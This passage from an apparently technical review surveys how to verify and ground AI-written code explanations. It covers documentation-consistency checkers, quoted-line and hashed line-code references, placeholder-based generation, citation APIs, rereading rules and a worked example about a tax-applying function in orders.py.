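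The researchers tested the tool on 71 Java methods with documentation that programmers later corrected, and on the corrected versions. With the first step alone, it found 41 of the inconsistencies and raised 27 false alarms. With both steps, it found only 15 but also raised only 2 false alarms, for a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.21. Most misses happened because the tests didn't compile or because none of them checked the part that was wrong.

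Precision also depends on how common errors are, and it fell to 0.39 when only a tenth of the methods had inaccurate documentation. In nine real projects where the tool found genuine inconsistencies, it examined 7,756 functions and raised 74 alarms, of which 30 were correct. The researchers considered 13 of these serious enough to report, and the projects have since fixed 10. Many of the false alarms arose because the tests and the new code shared a wrong assumption, which the second step cannot detect.

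In *METAMON*, Lee, An and Yoo (2025) use conventional software to run the code and record what it does, then have a language model judge whether each recorded result agrees with the documentation. In one example, a faulty method returned "ine" as the package name in "line.separator", although its documentation implied "line". To make the answers more reliable, they also ask the model about the opposite result, since a consistent judge should reverse its answer. On 9,482 pairs, half of them with wrong results, precision was 0.72 and recall 0.48.

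CASCADE and METAMON both check documentation that people wrote. AI explanations often include more detail about how a function works internally, which tests of the function's results may not check.

### The four approaches applied to explanation B

According to Explanation B, `compute_total` "taxes each order before checking that it is active". None of these researchers tested it, but we can work out how their methods would probably handle it.

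| Approach | What would reveal the mistake | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Entity tracing | The judge sees that line 10 is outside the loop | A good judge catches it |
| AI judge of a comment | The same, if the diff includes the loop | Depends on the diff |
| Statistical signals | Unusual confidence or attribution | They probably miss it |
| Tests | An input for which the order of the steps matters | Ordinary tests miss it |

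With entity tracing, B passes the matching step, so the result depends on the judge. The function has only six lines and calls nothing else, so a current model would probably identify where the tax is.

A judge of review comments might not be able to see the loop. The earlier diff that raised the tax rate covers only the first four lines of orders.py. If B were a comment on that change, the judge should reject it for lack of evidence, but for the same reason it should also reject a correct statement that the code applies the tax after the loop.

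Statistical signals are the least promising, since B copies its name correctly and reads like a normal description. B resembles the comment about `tlsClientConfig`, which made a wrong point using correct names. Even if B got a suspicious score, the score wouldn't show which part to check.

A test with ordinary orders would miss B's mistake, since the total is the same either way. A more unusual input reveals it:

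```
compute_total([{"active": False}])
```

This order is inactive and has no price. If the code taxed each order before checking whether it was active, it would look up the price and stop with a KeyError. The real function skips the order and returns 0. A test that expected the KeyError would fail on orders.py and pass on new code written from B, which is the pattern CASCADE reports. But the model would have to leave the price out of the test order, and nothing in B particularly suggests doing that.

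## Writing explanations whose references come from the source

Existence and support checks look for mistakes in an explanation a model has already written. Software can also prevent some of those mistakes by supplying the names and line numbers itself, so the model only has to indicate which piece of code it means.

### Quoting a line and finding its number

A model can indicate a line by copying it, much as FLAME had models mark faulty lines instead of numbering them. An explanation of orders.py could contain a quotation where the line number would go:

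```
The function adds the tax at the end.
QUOTE: return total * (1 + TAX)
```

A program searches orders.py for the quotation, finds it on line 10 and prints "The function adds the tax at the end (orders.py:10)". The search has three possible outcomes:

```
found once:           print the line number
not found:            ask the model to quote the line again
found several times:  ask for a longer quotation
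```

Many coding agents already edit files this way. Anthropic's *Text editor tool* describes a command in which Claude gives the old text and its replacement. The old text must match the file exactly, including spaces, and occur only once. Otherwise the software should return an error, such as "Found 3 matches", so that Claude can try again.

Short quotations often match in several places. The word "total" appears on four of the ten lines of orders.py. Whole lines can repeat too. If somebody added a function for refunds, it would probably also contain `total = 0`, and the model would have to quote two lines to identify the one in `compute_total`:

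```
def compute_total(orders):
    total = 0
```

In *Copy-as-Decode*, Liu (2026) measured how often repeated text causes trouble by turning known correct edits into search-and-replace instructions and applying them. Depending on the collection, 6 to 19 per cent of the edits failed to reproduce the right result. OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* deals with the problem by telling the model to include three lines above and below each change, and to add the name of the class or function if those lines aren't enough.

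#### Wrong spaces and misquotations

Line 9 of orders.py starts with twelve spaces, so an exact search for a quotation that starts with eight would fail. Some tools then try a looser search. The tool in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) tries nine methods in order until one finds a match. The first requires an exact match, and a later one ignores indentation and blank lines. Whichever method succeeds, the tool returns the file's text instead of the model's version.

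Software that explains Python should do the same, because Python's indentation has meaning. The return statement on line 10 would be inside the loop if it were indented four more spaces. A search that ignores indentation can't tell the two versions apart, but a reader who sees the real line can.

Models from the GPT-4 period often misquoted code in small ways. Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy*, an article about a coding assistant's edit format, lists missing comments and blank lines among the common mistakes. Turning off flexible matching caused nine times as many editing errors.

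Newer models may make fewer small slips. In *Hashline vs Replace*, nwyin examined 20 failed edits by three models. In about 11, the model quoted text it had made up. In about 8, it copied printed line numbers into the quotation, and only one edit had a problem with spaces. Software could remove the line numbers automatically, but the instructions for an editing tool in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) tell the model to remove them.

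An invented quotation does little harm because the search for it fails. If explanation A quoted `def calculate_total(orders):`, the program would find no such line and could prompt the model again. But the search checks only the quotation, so explanation A could quote line 5 correctly and still give the function's name as `calculate_total` in the sentence before. Explanation B could quote line 10 as evidence that the code "taxes each order before checking that it is active", and the program would add a correct line number to a false claim. A reader who followed the reference would at least see the line that disproves the claim.

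#### A short code for each line

Software can also label every line before the model reads the file, so that the model copies a label instead of a whole line. _can1357 (2026), in *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon*, proposes a label made of the line number and a two- or three-character code calculated from the line's text. With made-up codes, the end of orders.py might look like this:

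```
 9:4e|            total += order["price"]
10:b7|    return total * (1 + TAX)
```

To refer to the return statement, the model writes `10:b7`. The software recalculates the code for line 10 and accepts the reference if the result is still b7. The code wouldn't match if the model wrote `9:b7` by mistake, and it probably wouldn't match if somebody had edited the file and moved the statement. Plain numbers, such as the numbered tags in *A Method for Line Number Referencing in Large Language Models* (Phoenix, 2025), don't protect against either problem.

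These codes don't catch every wrong reference. If the code is two characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f, there are 256 possible codes, so about one in 256 wrong lines would have the right code by chance. Identical lines always have the same code, so a reference to the wrong one of two `total = 0` lines would pass. The model can also choose the wrong line and copy its label correctly.

### Evidence from editing tools

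Developers of coding agents have done more than writers of explanations to test ways of pointing to code, because an edit in the wrong place usually breaks the program. In their tests, matching text has mostly worked better than using line numbers.

In *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder 7B separately on several edit formats and tested it on five sets of editing tasks. The table gives the average share of tasks the model solved in one attempt.

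| How the model showed where to edit | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Line numbers, changed lines only | 14.1% |
| The same, with numbers printed in the input | 31.1% |
| Line numbers, with three lines of context | 33.2% |
| The same, with numbers printed in the input | 37.7% |
| Quoted text, just long enough to be unique | 45.7% |
| Quoted text, with at least three lines of context | 54.4% |
| No location: the model rewrote all the code | 57.1% |

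Printing the line numbers more than doubled the lowest score, but quoting still scored higher. Longer quotations also scored higher than shorter ones, even though the shorter ones were already unique.

These figures probably exaggerate the advantage for explanations. A diff header has four numbers, and the software in this test relied on them alone. An explanation usually needs only one number, and a small error in it does less damage. When Liu randomly moved the ends of correct line ranges by up to one line, the share of edits that were exactly right fell from 100 to 15 per cent. But if an explanation of orders.py sent a reader to line 9 instead of line 10, the reader would probably notice the return statement just below.

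The laboratories' own guidance also mostly avoids line numbers. OpenAI's recommended patch format doesn't use them, and OpenAI still demonstrates its patch tool with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reports that two other edit formats also had high success rates with GPT-4.1, and notes that neither uses line numbers. Aider told GPT-4 Turbo to leave line numbers out of diffs because it was "terrible at working with source code line numbers". Anthropic's editing tool replaces code by matching text, but its command for inserting new text takes a line number.

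However, matching text doesn't guarantee a good result. OpenAI trained GPT-4.1 extensively on its patch format, and models from other companies can make frequent errors with it. _can1357 found that 50.7 per cent of Grok 4's patches and 46.2 per cent of GLM-4.7's were faulty. Any format's success may therefore depend partly on training.

The evidence for line codes is mixed. _can1357 planted small bugs in JavaScript files and had 16 models fix them using patches, search-and-replace or line codes. Grok Code Fast 1 solved 6.7 per cent of the tasks with patches and 68.3 per cent with line codes, mainly because it handled patches so badly. Line codes matched or beat search-and-replace for most models, but the gains were much smaller.

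nwyin repeated the comparison with three models and 20 tasks in each of three programming languages. Adding up the three models' results gives 60 attempts for each combination:

| Language | Solved with quoted text | Solved with line codes |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 50 of 60 | 41 of 60 |
| TypeScript | 48 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
| Rust | 45 of 60 | 47 of 60 |

Quoting did better in Python, and the two formats were about equal in the other languages. The sample is small, and the tests measure both whether the model found the right place and whether it fixed the bug. They don't show how often a model would copy the wrong label when explaining code.

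### Placeholders

A quotation supplies a line number, but the model still writes the function's name in its own sentence. To prevent errors there too, the model can leave gaps for software to fill. For orders.py, a parser could list `compute_total` as f1, and the model could write:

```
{f1.name}, defined at line {f1.line}, adds the active prices and then tax.
```

Software replaces the parts in curly brackets with details from the parser's list. The reader sees "compute_total, defined at line 5, adds the active prices and then tax", which is explanation A with both details corrected.

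In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) tested this approach on tables of data rather than code. Their method, SymGen, gives a model a table, such as the statistics of a basketball game, and has it write a summary with placeholders for the values. Readers can move the cursor over a value in the finished summary to see where it came from. The model can also put a calculation in a placeholder, so for orders.py it could turn the tax rate of 0.2 into 20 per cent.

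Three of the researchers checked the placeholders in summaries of 20 games. GPT-3.5 had chosen the right placeholder 99.8 per cent of the time and GPT-4 99.5 per cent. For comparison, they had software search the finished text for values from the table and link each one to its source. Only 35 to 46 per cent of those links were right, because a number such as 30 can appear many times in a table. The same problem would arise with code if software had to match every "5" in a finished explanation to its source.

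Placeholders sometimes made the answers worse. On 32 questions about company finances, GPT-3.5 gave an acceptable answer 94 per cent of the time in ordinary prose but only 66 per cent of the time with placeholders. GPT-4's figures were 94 and 88 per cent. The 88 rose to 91 when GPT-4 wrote ordinary prose first and then rewrote it with placeholders, but this takes about twice as many tokens. These models are three years old, and newer ones may handle the format better.

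The researchers also had 60 people look for errors in the basketball summaries. People with links to the data took 20 per cent less time on average and felt 5 per cent more confident in their answers, but were no more likely to find the errors. Each error was a placeholder for the wrong value, so its link led to the real source of a number that didn't belong in the sentence.

The choice of placeholder names affects which errors are visible. If the model has to write `{compute_total.line}`, it may write `{calculate_total.line}` instead, and the software will find nothing to fill in, in which case SymGen prints "undefined". With short names such as f1 and f2, the model can't invent a function, but if it confuses them, the reader gets a real name and line number for the wrong function.

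Software has to give the model this list, and a large project may have thousands of functions. The model can also ignore the placeholders and write a name directly. A parser would need to cover every kind of detail in the explanation, but although it could give the position of line 10, it has no name for "the step that applies the tax". *CODESTRUCT* (2026) shows that agents can work with parsed code in a similar way when they edit. When agents had to match text because they lacked the command for editing the parsed structure, GPT-5-mini's costs rose by 38.7 per cent, though its accuracy fell by only 1.4 percentage points.

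Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge that the design does not check the words around a placeholder. Explanation B would still be wrong about the tax if it used the same two placeholders as the example above.

### Citation features

Some services return the location of the source text as part of the answer. In Deterministic Quoting, which Willison credits to Matt Yeung, software copies quotations directly from the documents so that the model can't change them. Anthropic's *Citations* describes a similar built-in feature. A developer supplies documents with a request, and Claude's answer comes back in pieces, some with links to passages in those documents.

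The feature divides ordinary text into sentences, which doesn't suit code. Developers can instead divide a document into blocks themselves. For orders.py, they could make each of the eight non-blank lines a block and keep a list of the original line numbers:

| Block | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line in orders.py | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

A citation of the return statement would then contain:

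```
cited_text:         return total * (1 + TAX)
document_title:     orders.py
start_block_index:  7
end_block_index:    8
```

Block numbering starts at 0, and the end index is the first block after the passage, so this citation covers only block 7. The developer's software looks up block 7 in the list and prints "orders.py:10". The file name comes from the title the developer gave the document, so the model doesn't have to write the file name either.

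An earlier version of Anthropic's *Citations* says that citations are "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents", but the current version has dropped that sentence. Anthropic's example code for citations comes with a note that the feature won't return citations to documents or locations outside the sources supplied. Together these amount to a check that the cited passage exists and contains the quoted text.

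The guarantee doesn't cover whether an answer has any citations. According to the current documentation, a developer who asks for particular values, such as the colour of the grass in a short text, may not get a citation for each one. Asking for the answer only in JSON, a format for structured data, may produce few citations or none.

Anthropic says the cited passages support each claim, but doesn't guarantee it. The earlier version says the feature was significantly more likely than prompts alone to cite the most relevant passages, but gives no figures. Claude could therefore cite line 10 for explanation B. It could also write calculate_total next to a citation of line 5, and the reader would have to check the quoted text to find the right name.

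### Rereading before answering

An agent that can open files can look up a detail just before it answers. After the earlier edit to orders.py, for example, a search for `def compute_total` would return line 7 instead of the outdated line 5.

Agents don't always take line numbers from the edited file. In the worked example in Anthropic's *Text editor tool*, Claude opens a file with numbered lines, adds a missing colon and then explains that the error was on line 19. That number came from the listing it saw before the edit, and was still right because adding a colon doesn't move any lines.

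Software could require an agent to reread a file before citing it. The editing tool described in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* already blocks changes to a file unless the agent has read it during the conversation. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes a stronger rule in an agent called Hermes. If Hermes has changed code and hasn't gathered new evidence that it works, the software blocks its final answer and makes it continue. A similar rule could block an answer that cites a file the agent hasn't opened since the last change.

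Rereading takes time and tokens, especially with long files, and developers sometimes discourage it. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* suggests instructing the model to stop if it keeps rereading the same files without clear progress. Searching for one name takes much less time and far fewer tokens than opening a file again, and it is usually enough to correct a line number.

None of these documents compares the same agent's references with and without rereading, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The edit-format tests don't show it either, because they measure completed edits. Rereading can't help much if the agent searches for the wrong function, or if somebody changes the file after the search. An agent that has misunderstood the code may also reread line 10 and repeat explanation B with an up-to-date line number.

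### Leaving out the line number

An explanation can also name the function and leave out the line number, so there is no number to get wrong. For example, "compute_total in orders.py adds the active prices and then tax" stays correct if somebody adds lines above the function. Most editors can jump from a function's name to its definition, so in a ten-line file the reader loses almost nothing.

If two files define the same name, adding the path shows which one is meant. A name is less useful in a long function, where it leads only to the start of several hundred lines, and some code has no name of its own, such as one of many calls to the same function. In both cases, a short quotation can identify the line, and the reader can search for it.

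Whether to include a number depends on how likely it is to be right. Suppose a correct line number saves the reader *s* seconds and a wrong one wastes *w* seconds. Including it saves time on average if the probability that it is right, *p*, satisfies:

p > w / (s + w)

If a correct line number saves 20 seconds and a wrong one wastes 60, including the number saves time on average only when *p*, the chance that it is correct, is above 75 per cent. That chance should be well above 75 per cent for a number that software has just looked up, but it may not be for one that a model counted in a long file. The calculation leaves out the harm done when a wrong number makes a false explanation more convincing.

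OpenAI's suggested instructions for GPT-5.3-Codex require a file path, make the line number optional, and forbid line ranges. Leaving out the end of the range gives the model one less number to get wrong, but the reference no longer shows the reader where the relevant code ends.

An experiment suggests that models correct code less reliably when review comments don't point to the code that needs changing. Lamberti (2026), in *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost*, asked seven models to correct R programs. Some requests only listed the changes. Others also gave a line number for each change, quoted the code there and usually described the change in more detail. With the second kind, four of the five smaller models produced correct programs 24 to 46 per cent more often. Further tests indicated that most of the gain came from the quoted code. When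 the locations were wrong, the models followed them and got far fewer programs right.

The readers in that experiment were models, and people may be better at noticing a misplaced comment. The result is still a reason to keep a quotation when the line number is doubtful. Explanation B would be harder to check without either, because its reader would have to find line 10 without help.
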